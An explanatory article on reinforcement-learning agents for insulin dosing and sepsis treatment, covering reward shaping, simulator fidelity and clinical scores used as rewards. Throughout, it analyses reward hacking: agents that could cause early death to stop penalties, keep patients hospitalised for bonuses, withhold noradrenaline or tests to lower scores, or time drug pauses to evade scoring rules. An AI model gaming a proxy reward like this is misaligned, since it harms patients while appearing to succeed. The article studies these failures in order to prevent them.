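# Reinforcement-learning agents trained on simulated patients: reward design and the gap between simulator and clinic

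## How an agent learns to treat a simulated patient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to get higher scores. Researchers have applied it to insulin dosing in diabetes, fluid and drug choices in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and mechanical ventilation. Trial and error on real patients would injure people, so this work relies on hospital records or on a simulated patient, a program that takes in a treatment and returns the patient's next condition.

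An agent can do very well on a simulated patient and still treat real ones badly. The reward it learned to increase may not measure what clinicians want, or the simulated patient may not respond as a real one does. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

### One insulin agent, step by step

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages health over time, and too much can cause coma or death. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a separate agent for each of 30 simulated patients to run an insulin pump without being told about meals.

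Every five minutes the agent observes the last four hours of glucose sensor readings and insulin doses, 48 numbers of each. Its policy, the rule that picks a treatment from what the agent observes, is a neural network that turns these numbers into a dose. During training the network produces a spread of possible doses and the program draws one at random, so the agent keeps trying doses that it does not yet rate highly. Half of the network's output range means no insulin, and the other half covers doses up to roughly what the patient would take for a normal meal.

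Suppose breakfast arrives at seven. The simulator moves the carbohydrate through the stomach and gut into the blood, moves the injected insulin in from under the skin, and works out how much glucose the liver releases and how much the tissues take up. It then returns the next sensor reading, and with it the reward, the number that the agent receives after each step. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a glucose risk index:

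reward = −10 × [3.355 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.793)]²

where b is the glucose reading in mg/dL. The index is zero near 139 and climbs in both directions, more steeply on the low side. At 70 and at 280 it comes to about 22 (the paper gives 25, but its constants do not quite produce that). At 50 and at 400 it comes to about 50. So a fall of 20 below the lower mark costs as much as a rise of 120 above the upper one.

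The agent's goal is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the simulation:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.99. With five-minute steps, the weight on a reward halves every six hours or just under, and a reward a day ahead counts for about 5.5% as much as an immediate one.

The agent learns through a second network, the critic, which estimates the return that will follow a given dose after a given observation. The program stores every step (observation, dose, reward, next observation) and replays the stored steps in batches. For each step, it moves the critic's estimate slightly towards a target equal to the reward received plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next observation. It then shifts the policy towards the doses that the critic rates higher, with a small bonus for keeping some randomness. After enough simulated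 breakfasts, the policy gives insulin promptly when glucose is rising and no insulin has been given recently. In Fox and colleagues' comparison, the trained agents delivered most of their post-meal insulin within an hour, while the conventional controller took more than 90 minutes.

Training from scratch took about 16.5 simulated years per patient. Agents with less than about 2.7 years of training still let glucose fall below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is very unlikely, in more than 17% of ten-day runs, so this training could not be done on a real person.

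The agents reached a median risk of 6.50, against 8.86 for the conventional controller. The gain came from fewer lows, which the risk index penalizes most heavily. Time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, barely changed (72.7% against 71.7%), and time above the range rose slightly. Many clinicians would accept that trade-off, but the choice of index as the reward fixed it in advance.

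Fox and colleagues also found a flaw in this reward. Every reward is zero or below, so the surest way for an agent to stop losing points is to end the episode, which happens early when glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. The true objective is what clinicians want for the patient, which is good control over a long life. The risk index is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for that objective, and an agent could improve it by causing a quick death. Raising a proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective is called reward hacking. The remedy was a penalty of 100,000 points for ending an episode this way. Even when it lies a whole day ahead, the penalty lowers the return by about 5,500, whereas a steady risk of 6.5 at every step for ever lowers it by only 650. On six of the simulated patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic lows from 4.2% of runs to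 0.2%.

### What the agent cannot observe

The simulator tracks 13 variables inside the patient, but the agent gets only a sensor trace and a list of doses. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes as a noisy proxy for glucose in the blood. Two patients can both have a reading of 120 when one has fasted all night and the other has just eaten a bowl of pasta. They need different doses, so the agent cannot choose the right dose from the current reading alone.

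Most reinforcement-learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. When the agent gets only a partial or noisy view of that state, the problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The usual response is to give the agent some history, which is the reason for the four hours of readings. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), which trained a later insulin agent on the same simulator, also supplied running estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body.

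Researchers can use a simulator to measure how much missing information affects an agent's performance. When Fox and colleagues gave an agent all 13 variables, median risk fell from 6.50 to 3.58. With only the partial view but automatic doses for announced meals, an agent reached 4.24, so unannounced meals seem to account for roughly three-quarters of the difference. No one can run that comparison on a hospital ward, because the patient's full state isn't recorded.

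### Kinds of simulated patient

The insulin agent trains on the UVA/Padova simulator, which divides the body into compartments and models the flows between them with differential equations (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). The liver's glucose output, for example, is k₁ − k₂G − k₃X, where G is the glucose in the blood, X is a delayed insulin signal and the k's differ from person to person. A virtual patient is one full set of such constants, drawn at random from a distribution meant to cover real variation. The full version has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Since 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted the simulator in place of preclinical animal trials of some insulin treatments. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance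 in the body. The simulator is used to rule out poor designs and to test extreme situations cheaply.

Whole-body engines apply the same idea to many organs at once. The Pulse Physiology Engine models regions of the body as electrical circuits, using resistors and capacitors to represent the behaviour of vessels and lungs, and adds equations for how drugs spread and act. *Computational simulation to assess patient safety of uncompensated COVID-19 two-patient ventilator sharing* used it to model two patients on one ventilator. Kitware, which distributes Pulse, presents it as a tool for medical education, research and training.

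When researchers can't write down equations for how a patient responds to treatment, they fit a model to hospital records. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes GYMIC, a neural network trained on intensive-care records of sepsis to predict a patient's next 46 measurements after any of 25 choices of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Such a model learns only from the treatments doctors gave. In GYMIC, a few rare treatments cure every simulated patient because they appear only a handful of times in the records and all the patients who received them lived.

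Simulators built from hand-written rules are cruder but easier to inspect. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a small sepsis simulator with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation). The patient goes home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies when three signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The simulator is much simpler than real sepsis, but researchers know every rule that governs it.

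A language model can also play the patient. The designer gives it a case file, say a young man whose stomach pain has moved to the lower right, and tells it to answer as he would. The agent is usually a second language model that asks questions, orders tests and names a diagnosis. Its reward comes from a check against the case file or from another model that grades the conversation. The simulation has no underlying model of physiology, so the patient's responses depend on the case file and on what the language model learned from its training text.

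### Clinical scores and what they were for

For insulin dosing, the reward can be based on the sensor's readings. In intensive care, the most important outcome is survival, which is known only at the end. *medR* (2026) lists the rewards in common use there: +100 for survival and −100 for death with nothing in between, a step-by-step reward for changes in the patient's condition, or a weighted mix of the two. When only the final outcome is rewarded, the agent has to work out which of many earlier decisions led to it. To speed learning, designers often add step-by-step terms taken from clinical scores. The result is called a shaped reward.

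- SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. Its purpose is to describe how far a patient's organs have failed.
- NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2) adds points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, for a total between 0 and 20. It exists so that ward staff notice a deteriorating patient and call for help.
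- APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) takes the worst values from the first 24 hours of intensive care, with points for age and chronic illness. It sorts patients by severity, so that hospitals and researchers can compare like with like.
- The glucose risk index puts highs and lows on one scale, so that a single number can sum up the danger in a long run of readings.

Designers use severity scores such as NEWS2 and SOFA in rewards because clinicians recognise them and most of the measurements behind them are already in the records. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes a reward equal to minus the NEWS2 total divided by 20 at each step, then −1 for death or 0 for survival at the end. *medDreamer* (2025) builds its sepsis reward from changes in SOFA and in blood lactate, plus a final term for survival.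 These scores were not designed as training targets, and a score that tracks illness well when doctors only monitor it may track it less well once an agent is trained to change it.

### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of past records, without trying new actions. It is least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom gave. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain that the critic tends to overestimate the return from combinations of patient and treatment that the records lack, and nothing in the data corrects the error. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how a new policy would perform, has a related problem. A standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each past patient's return by a weight, which is the probability of the recorded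 treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the doctors' policy. Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose and the doctors gave that dose half the time. Over ten decisions, only one record in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. That record gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so a database of 4,000 patients provides only about four usable records.

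### Telling the two faults apart

Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator can illustrate both a wrong reward and an unfaithful simulator if its full rules are treated as the real ward. The true objective is to send patients home alive, and the right reward is the one they used, +1 for discharge and −1 for death. A wrong reward would be +1 for every step on which all the recorded vital signs are normal and nothing for discharge. The faithful simulator is the full set of rules, and the unfaithful one is a model that Oberst and Sontag fitted to 1,000 recorded episodes after removing glucose and diabetes from the data.

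| | Faithful simulator | Unfaithful simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reward** | The agent treats until all four signs are normal, then stops. Return climbs, and patients on the ward go home. | The agent stops treatment once the three recorded signs are normal, even if glucose is dangerously low. Return climbs, and the ward does worse than under its doctors. |
| **Wrong reward** | The agent leaves a drug running in a stable patient, because discharge would end the supply of points. Return climbs, and hardly anyone goes home. | The agent leaves a drug running and cannot detect low glucose. Return climbs, and hardly anyone goes home. |

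The bottom row is a thought experiment, but Oberst and Sontag ran the experiment in the top right cell. Their "doctors" followed a near-optimal policy that took account of glucose and diabetes. Low glucose is uncommon, so in the fitted model, stopping treatment when three signs were normal nearly always led to discharge. The new policy scored higher than the doctors' policy both in runs inside that model and in importance sampling on the original records, but fresh runs under the full rules showed that it was worse. This drop in performance between a simulator and the patients it represents is the sim-to-real gap.

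The training curve, which plots return against training time, climbs and levels off in all four cells. Plotting another outcome from the same simulator, such as how many patients go home, will reveal a reward fault. *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) describes an agent trained to treat simulated sepsis with immune-signalling molecules. Its return reached an early peak around episode 125, when few patients were healing. Later, healing and death both fell almost to zero while episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit, because the agent had learned to keep patients alive without curing them. It began to heal them quickly only around episode 1,000. The healing rate revealed the earlier failure to cure patients, which the return alone would not have done.

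Plotting simulated deaths and discharges won't expose a fault in the simulator, because they come from the same mistaken model as the rewards. Finding the fault requires evidence from outside the simulator. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) compared a fitted model's predicted courses with the full medical notes of the same patients. In two of the predicted courses, the patient left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which clinicians would not expect.

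The bottom right cell shows another problem. The fitted model wrongly predicts that patients with dangerously low glucose will be discharged if treatment stops. An agent trained on the wrong reward never stops treatment, so this error doesn't show in its behavior. Once the reward is corrected, the agent starts taking these patients off treatment.

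## Why a reward built from a clinical score can mislead

Even if the simulated patient is perfectly faithful, an agent can learn to choose poor treatments because of a reward term that the designer added only to make learning feasible.

*medR* follows sepsis patients for 72 hours, and every hour the agent picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A reward based only on survival gives a single number for all 72 choices, at the end. If a patient gets 71 sensible doses and one reckless one and then dies, the −100 for his death doesn't identify the reckless dose. Riachi and colleagues warn that such a reward therefore needs more data and makes estimates from past records noisier. It also leaves out other things clinicians want, such as a shorter stay.

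Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup point out in *Reward the Reward Designer* that medicine, unlike games, has no running score, so designers use a clinical score such as SOFA. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 10 to 8 overnight, the agent gets 2 points in the morning. Whether those points change the policy the agent learns depends on exactly how the designer awards them.

### The shaping theorem

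In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a simple example. The agent loses 1 point for every move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. One move forward and one move back therefore earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. The agent can repeat this pair forever, and without discounting its total eventually passes 100. Subtracting a further 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this, because the pair then loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus.

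Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a theorem. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Under conditions given below, any policy that is best with F is also best without it, and the reverse. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added term may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about how states follow one another. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.)

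The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Call the states of an episode s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return multiplies each later reward by one more factor of γ, so over three steps the added terms contribute:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each step subtracts what the step before it added, and only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) survives. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for an episode of N steps:

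shaped return = return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't influence Φ(first state), because the patient arrives in that state before the first decision. If Φ is zero in the last state, the middle term vanishes, and shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. The gaps between policies therefore don't change, so the best policy stays best and a nearly best policy stays nearly best. In an episode that never ends, the middle term vanishes anyway, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero.

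The cancellation requires that Φ depend only on the state and that the shaping term use the same γ as the return. Klassen adds that, without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward, and Φ must be zero there.

The theorem is about the best policy, which a learner with limited data may never find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes what shaping does during learning. In Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return for each state and action, adding F has the same effect as raising every starting estimate by Φ(s). The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and shaping speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good that guess is. The ideal guess would be the best return achievable from each state, so an estimate of the patient's chance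 of survival is a natural choice, and the negative of the SOFA total is a cruder proxy for that chance.

### The end of the episode

Requiring Φ to be zero at the end produces some odd-looking rewards. Suppose Φ = −SOFA, γ = 1 (to keep the numbers whole), and a patient arrives with a SOFA of 10. If he improves to 2, the shaping terms add 8 points. When he goes home, the potential moves from −2 to 0, which adds 2 more. If he worsens to 15 instead, the shaping terms subtract 5 points. When he dies, the potential moves from −15 to 0, so the shaping term for dying is +15.

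That +15 makes the shaping rewards for the two patients add up to the same total, 10 points each, though a designer who printed out the rewards would probably take it for a bug. If the base reward (the reward before shaping) is +100 for survival and −100 for death, the survivor ends with 110 and the patient who dies with −90. The gap is 200, the same as without shaping.

If the designer doesn't set the final state's potential to zero, that potential can outweigh the base reward. Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

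The hospital version of this problem could come from a blank record. Say the base reward is +1 for discharge and −1 for death, and the program stores dead patients with empty measurements, which add up to a SOFA of 0. A survivor leaves with a SOFA of 3. The final potential is then −3 for the survivor and 0 for the patient who died, so survival totals 1 − 3 = −2 while death totals −1, and death earns the higher reward. With a base reward of ±100, survival would still score higher despite the same mistake, which is one reason it could go unnoticed for a long time.

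Grześ also points out that when an episode is cut off after a fixed number of steps, its last state counts as an end state, whatever the patient's condition. A program that stops every episode at 72 hours therefore has to set the potential to zero at hour 72, even if the patient is still in hospital.

The theorem doesn't help if the base reward is wrong, because it preserves the best policy for whatever base reward the designer chose. If that reward is +1 for every step with normal vital signs, the best policy leaves a drug running to avoid discharge, and it remains the best policy under every potential. *medR* makes the same point about mortality, arguing that preserving the best policy is only worth doing if survival already defines ideal behaviour. A reward for survival alone scores a patient who leaves on permanent dialysis the same as one who recovers fully.

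### When the change in score is the only reward

Some designers drop the base reward and keep only the potential difference. *medR* does this, with a charge for treatment subtracted. Leaving that charge aside, the cancellation now works against the designer, because the return is just

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last potential is set to zero, every policy earns the same return and the agent has nothing to learn. The designer therefore has to keep the last potential, which makes the final score the objective even if nobody intended that.

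The scores between the first and last don't affect the total reward. Suppose two patients go from a SOFA of 10 to 4 over ten hours, one without incident and the other after rising to 16. With Φ = −SOFA and γ = 0.99, both earn 10 − 4 × 0.904 = 6.38. A patient who dies suddenly when his last recorded SOFA was 3 earns more than either.

The length of the episode does matter, and its effect depends on an arbitrary choice. If the improvement from 10 to 4 takes 100 hours instead of ten, the return rises from 6.38 to 8.54 because discounting shrinks the final −4, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. A designer who prefers positive numbers might instead set Φ = 24 − SOFA, since 24 is the worst possible total. A clinician would consider this the same score reversed, but the return is now 4.09 for the ten-hour recovery and −6.68 for the 100-hour one, so the agent gains by finishing early.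 Adding 24 to the potential subtracts 0.24 points from the reward each hour.

### Paying for stable hours

Rewarding the agent for each hour the patient is stable can also mislead it, by teaching it never to discharge him. The bonus is appealing because stability is good and the reward arrives promptly. Suppose discharge gives 100 points, each stable hour gives b points, and the hourly discount factor γ is 0.99. If a patient is ready to go home, discharging him now gives 100 points, while keeping him one more hour and then discharging him gives b + 99. The agent therefore prefers to wait if b is greater than 1, and because it faces the same choice every hour, it never discharges him. At b = 2, keeping him forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 200 points.

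The risk of dying in hospital corrects this only when it is high. If death has a reward of −100, each extra hour carries a small chance of death, and the bonus is 2, the agent still keeps the patient there until that chance reaches about 0.5% an hour. At that rate, about 30% of patients would die within three days.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem for an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Bonuses for staying upright can add up to more than the reward for arriving, especially if turning towards the goal risks a fall. The simulated sepsis agent behaved in a similar way when it spent part of its training keeping patients alive without curing them.

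A potential Φ that is 50 when the patient is stable and 0 otherwise, including after discharge, can reward stability without this problem. The agent gains 49.5 points when the patient becomes stable, then loses 0.5 for each further stable hour and 50 at discharge. If it keeps the stable patient for ever, its discounted loss is also 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 points. Because shaping subtracts the same amount either way, the 100 points for discharge make discharge the better choice.

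### Paying for temporary improvement

Many people would omit the γ and write the shaping term as a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is almost the same when γ = 0.99. The agent's return still discounts later rewards, so an improvement now counts in full and the relapse that follows counts for slightly less.

If SOFA goes from 8 to 4 in one hour and back to 8 in the next, the agent gains 4 points and then loses 3.96 after discounting. It gains 0.04 points from each such cycle and none from keeping the patient at 8. The gain is larger when the relapse is slower. If a drug lowers SOFA from 8 to 4 for a day, after which it climbs to 9, the agent gains 4 points at once and loses 5 × 0.786 = 3.93 a day later. The treatment earns a total reward of 0.07 even though it leaves the patient sicker than before.

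With γ restored, the two-hour loop earns 0.16 points, the same as leaving the patient at a score of 8 for two hours. Wiewiora says that no loop of states brings a net benefit from potential-based shaping, which is true if the loop is compared with waiting.

This fault is fairly small. The plain difference equals the correct shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which for SOFA is a penalty of 0.01 points per SOFA point per hour. The penalty can't exceed 0.24 points an hour, or 24 points over any length of stay. It won't make an agent undo a recovery that it could keep, because relapsing from a SOFA score of 4 loses 4 points of reward and recovering again returns only 3.96 after discounting. Because survival and death are worth +100 and −100, the penalty will change only close decisions.

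Rewarding improvements without penalizing relapses, as in the first bicycle experiments, is much worse. The loop between scores of 8 and 4 then gives the agent 4 points every two hours, worth about 201 if it continues forever, which is more than the reward for saving the patient. The agent now gains by undoing a recovery, because the relapse carries no penalty and the next improvement is rewarded again.

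### Scores that count the treatment

Doctors often judge how ill a patient is by how much help he needs, and several clinical scores are built on the same idea. In the original SOFA, a patient on no drugs scores 1 point for circulation if his mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) is below 70 mmHg. A patient on noradrenaline, the vasopressor most used in sepsis, scores 3 points at any dose up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Innate Immune Response After Cardiac Arrest (INNATUS)* gives both values in its table, which changes the original score only by extending its top end. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* confirms that even an infusion well below 0.1 scores 3 once it has run for an hour.

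A patient with a pressure of 72 on noradrenaline at 0.08 scores 3. If the drug is stopped and his pressure falls to 66, he scores 1, so his score improves by 2 points even though his circulation is worse. Conversely, an untreated patient with a pressure of 66 scores 1, and the noradrenaline that restores his pressure raises his score to 3.

If the agent gets a point for each point that SOFA falls, and never loses those points later, stopping the drug earns 2 points. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, 2 points equal one percentage point of survival, so the agent will stop the drug whenever it expects this to raise the risk of death by less than one percentage point. If the reward is minus SOFA at every step, stopping avoids a 2-point penalty every hour, and the extra risk the agent will accept grows with each hour. Correct potential-based shaping would avoid the problem, because the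 shaping terms cancel by the end of the episode whatever the score contains.

In 2025 an international group published a revision, SOFA-2, drawing on records from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries (*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*). It assigns 2 points to a low dose of a vasopressor and still assigns 1 point to a pressure below 70 without drugs, according to the table in ACDIS's *Reviewing SOFA-2*. Dr. Oubre Digest's *SOFA-2 Update* defines a low dose as noradrenaline and adrenaline totalling less than 0.2, so 0.08 qualifies. Stopping the drug therefore still lowers the score, by 1 point instead of 2.

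NEWS2 has the same feature. In the chart from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), an oxygen saturation of 96% or more scores 0, 94–95% scores 1, and being on extra oxygen adds 2 whatever the saturation. A patient at 96% on oxygen therefore scores 2. If the oxygen is removed and his saturation falls to 94%, his score drops to 1. Even at 92% on air, he scores no more than he did on oxygen.

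| Score | With treatment | Without treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA, circulation | Pressure 72 on noradrenaline at 0.08: 3 | Pressure 66: 1 | −2 |
| SOFA-2, circulation | Pressure 72 on noradrenaline at 0.08: 2 | Pressure 66: 1 | −1 |
| SOFA, breathing | Oxygen ratio 150 on a ventilator: 3 | Oxygen ratio 150 off the ventilator: 2 | −1 |
| NEWS2, oxygen | Saturation 96% on oxygen: 2 | Saturation 94% on air: 1 | −1 |

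(The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Lower is worse.)

SOFA-2 narrows the circulation gap but brings more treatments into the total. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) lists non-invasive breathing support, machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs, dialysis, and treatment for delirium. An agent that could withhold delirium treatment might lower the brain score while leaving the patient delirious. SOFA-2 does sometimes count need as well as treatment. For example, a patient who qualifies for dialysis still scores for it when the hospital has none to offer, but that rule doesn't cover treatment that an agent decides not to give.

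An agent could also exploit the score's timing rules. In *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*, a vasopressor counted towards SOFA-2 only after an hour of continuous infusion. In a simulator with five-minute steps, an agent could pause the drug every 55 minutes, and a program that applied the rule literally would never count it. The pressure would stay above 70 and circulation would score 0. An agent might well learn this strategy in training, although no doctor would treat a patient this way.

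If the reward leaves out treatments and uses only measurements, an agent that previously had a reason to withhold noradrenaline may instead have a reason to give it to everyone. *medR* warns against one such reward, +1 whenever mean blood pressure lies between 70 and 80, because it encourages anything that raises the pressure directly. SOFA counts noradrenaline because a pressure of 72 that depends on the drug means something different from a pressure of 72 without it.

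### Charges that stop at death

Penalties create the opposite problem to bonuses for stable hours. Any reward that penalizes every step can give an agent an incentive to end the episode early, as it did for the insulin agent.

The NEWS2 reward described earlier can give a higher return for immediate death than for a full recovery. The reward at each step is minus the NEWS2 total divided by 20, and the final reward is −1 for death or 0 for survival. A patient with a NEWS2 of 10 therefore receives −0.5 per step. If he stays at 10 for three steps and then recovers completely, his return is −(0.5 + 0.495 + 0.49) = −1.49, with γ = 0.99. If he dies at once, his return is −1.

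To find the penalty that prevents this, call the charge per step c and the penalty for death D. Dying now gives −D. Living for ever at the same charge gives −c ÷ (1 − γ). The agent prefers life if

D > c ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the penalty D must exceed 50 for a patient with a NEWS2 of 10. The maximum NEWS2 of 20 subtracts 1 point from the reward at each step, so a penalty above 100 is large enough for every patient.

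The agent will postpone an unavoidable death only if the penalty for death, D, exceeds c ÷ (1 − γ), whatever the length of the delay. If no patient stays longer than 72 steps, the charges can't add up to more than 51.5, so a penalty of 60 is sufficient for patients who would survive. It is too small for a patient at the maximum charge who will die at the end of the 72 steps whatever the agent does. Dying now gives −60, while dying later gives −51.5 in charges and −60 × 0.485 = −29.1 for the death, or −80.6 in total, so the agent gains by bringing the death forward. With D = 120, dying now gives −120 and dying later gives −109.7, so the agent prefers the later death.

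Fox and colleagues' termination penalty of 100,000 for the insulin agent passes this test. The risk penalty at each step reaches about 360 just before the simulation ends a run for low glucose, so the threshold is about 36,000. Without discounting, no finite termination penalty is enough if an episode can continue indefinitely.

Another fix is to add a constant to the reward at every step so that it is never negative. Adding 1 point a step to the NEWS2 reward gives the agent between 0 and 1 point for every hour the patient lives. Death no longer spares the agent any negative rewards, but discharge now ends a series of positive ones, so the agent has a reason to keep the patient in hospital unless discharge earns about 100 points. The designer needs a large penalty for death if the hourly reward is negative, a large reward for discharge if it is positive, and perhaps both if its sign varies.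 However, *medR* notes that large end rewards often outweigh the step-by-step rewards, which were there to help the agent learn.

### Predicting death and preventing it

Someone who uses these scores every day could reasonably argue for training an agent to lower them, because they predict death and deterioration well. The Royal College of Physicians reports a comparison of NEWS, the first version of NEWS2, with 33 other early warning scores, on nearly 200,000 sets of observations from 35,585 hospital admissions. NEWS was the best at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, go unexpectedly to intensive care or die within 24 hours. SOFA also does well, although Lobo and colleagues note that its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict anything. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites a 0.77 probability that a patient who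 died had a higher SOFA score than one who lived, and 0.79 for SOFA-2, where guessing would give 0.5.

All these results come from patients receiving ordinary treatment. Doctors usually stop noradrenaline because the patient no longer needs it. Being off the drug predicts survival because of the recovery that came before, and an agent that stops the drug early doesn't produce that recovery.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients on noradrenaline, doctors stop the drug for 100 once their blood pressure holds, and 5 of those die. The other 100 still need the drug, and 30 of them die. In the records, patients taken off the drug therefore die a sixth as often as those kept on it. If an agent stopped the drug for everyone, a model fitted to these records would predict 10 deaths. But without the drug, perhaps 45 of the 100 patients who still need it would die. Total deaths would rise from 35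 to 50, even though every circulation score would fall or stay the same.

A reward based on a statistical model of death instead of a clinical score still depends on how clinicians treated their patients. Riachi and colleagues raise this objection to a sepsis reward that the agent earns by lowering the odds of death predicted by a model trained on hospital records. Once the agent treats differently, a patient with the same measurements may have a different risk, but the reward still reflects the old one. That reward is also a plain difference between successive predictions, without the discount factor γ.

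An agent trained on patient records can learn to associate an action with penalties even when the action has no effect on the score. Riachi and colleagues describe an agent that decided only when to order blood tests and was penalised for rises in SOFA. Ordering a test doesn't treat the patient, but doctors test their sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores tend to stay high. Frequent testing therefore goes with bad scores in the records, and the agent learns that testing severely ill patients leads to penalties. Riachi and colleagues also worry that any agent that controls its own measurements could avoid a blood test because the result might show a worsening infection and lower its reward.

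To show that lowering a score helps patients, someone would have to lower it with a particular treatment and find that more patients survived. This might be true of one treatment but not another. Fluids that restore a failing circulation and an order to stop noradrenaline can both lower SOFA by 2 points, and no one can tell from the score alone which of them lowered it.

A clinical score can mislead people in the same way. The Royal College of Physicians recorded a concern that NEWS had inadvertently encouraged staff to give too much oxygen to patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs clear carbon dioxide poorly and who do best with a saturation of 88–92%. On the ordinary scale, such a patient scores 3 at 90% on air, but only 2 if oxygen raises the saturation to 96%. NEWS2 added a second saturation scale for these patients, on which 90% on air scores 0 and 96% on oxygen scores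 4.

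## What simulated patients leave out, and why training finds it

Even with an ideal reward, an agent can learn bad treatment from a faulty simulator. The simulator may use the wrong constants, lack a mechanism or represent too few kinds of people. It may also give the agent perfect measurements, let the agent act only at regular times, simulate patients who follow every instruction, or allow doses nobody has checked.

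### Constants taken from healthy people

UVA/Padova simulates type 1 diabetes, but its developers fitted the 2008 version to data from 204 people without diabetes, according to *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016). Only that group had eaten a test meal containing chemical tracers, which let researchers separately measure how much glucose came from the gut, how much the liver made and how much the tissues used. To create virtual patients from these data, the developers replaced the body's own insulin with injected insulin and changed some averages. For instance, Dalla Man and colleagues assumed that the liver makes more glucose in type 1 diabetes. They left the spread of the model's constants, and the correlations between them, unchanged from the healthy group. They then made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults,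 and the adolescents less sensitive.

Visentin later compared the simulator with 96 after-meal glucose traces from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. For each trace, he gave 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin and picked the one whose glucose matched best. At low glucose, the 2008 version was accurate 40.7% of the time and the 2013 version 85.9%. The test is lenient because picking the best match from 100 candidates afterwards is much easier than predicting the trace beforehand. Even so, Visentin needed different virtual patients to match the same person's dinner and breakfast.

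He also fitted the model to 47 patients during 23-hour stays. It matched their glucose closely (R² of 0.96), but he had let insulin sensitivity and the speed of glucose absorption change between meals, which the simulator of the time didn't allow.

### Missing mechanisms

*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* notes that the 2008 version underestimated low glucose. To correct this, the 2013 version added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when the level falls, and made insulin's effect stronger as glucose drops.

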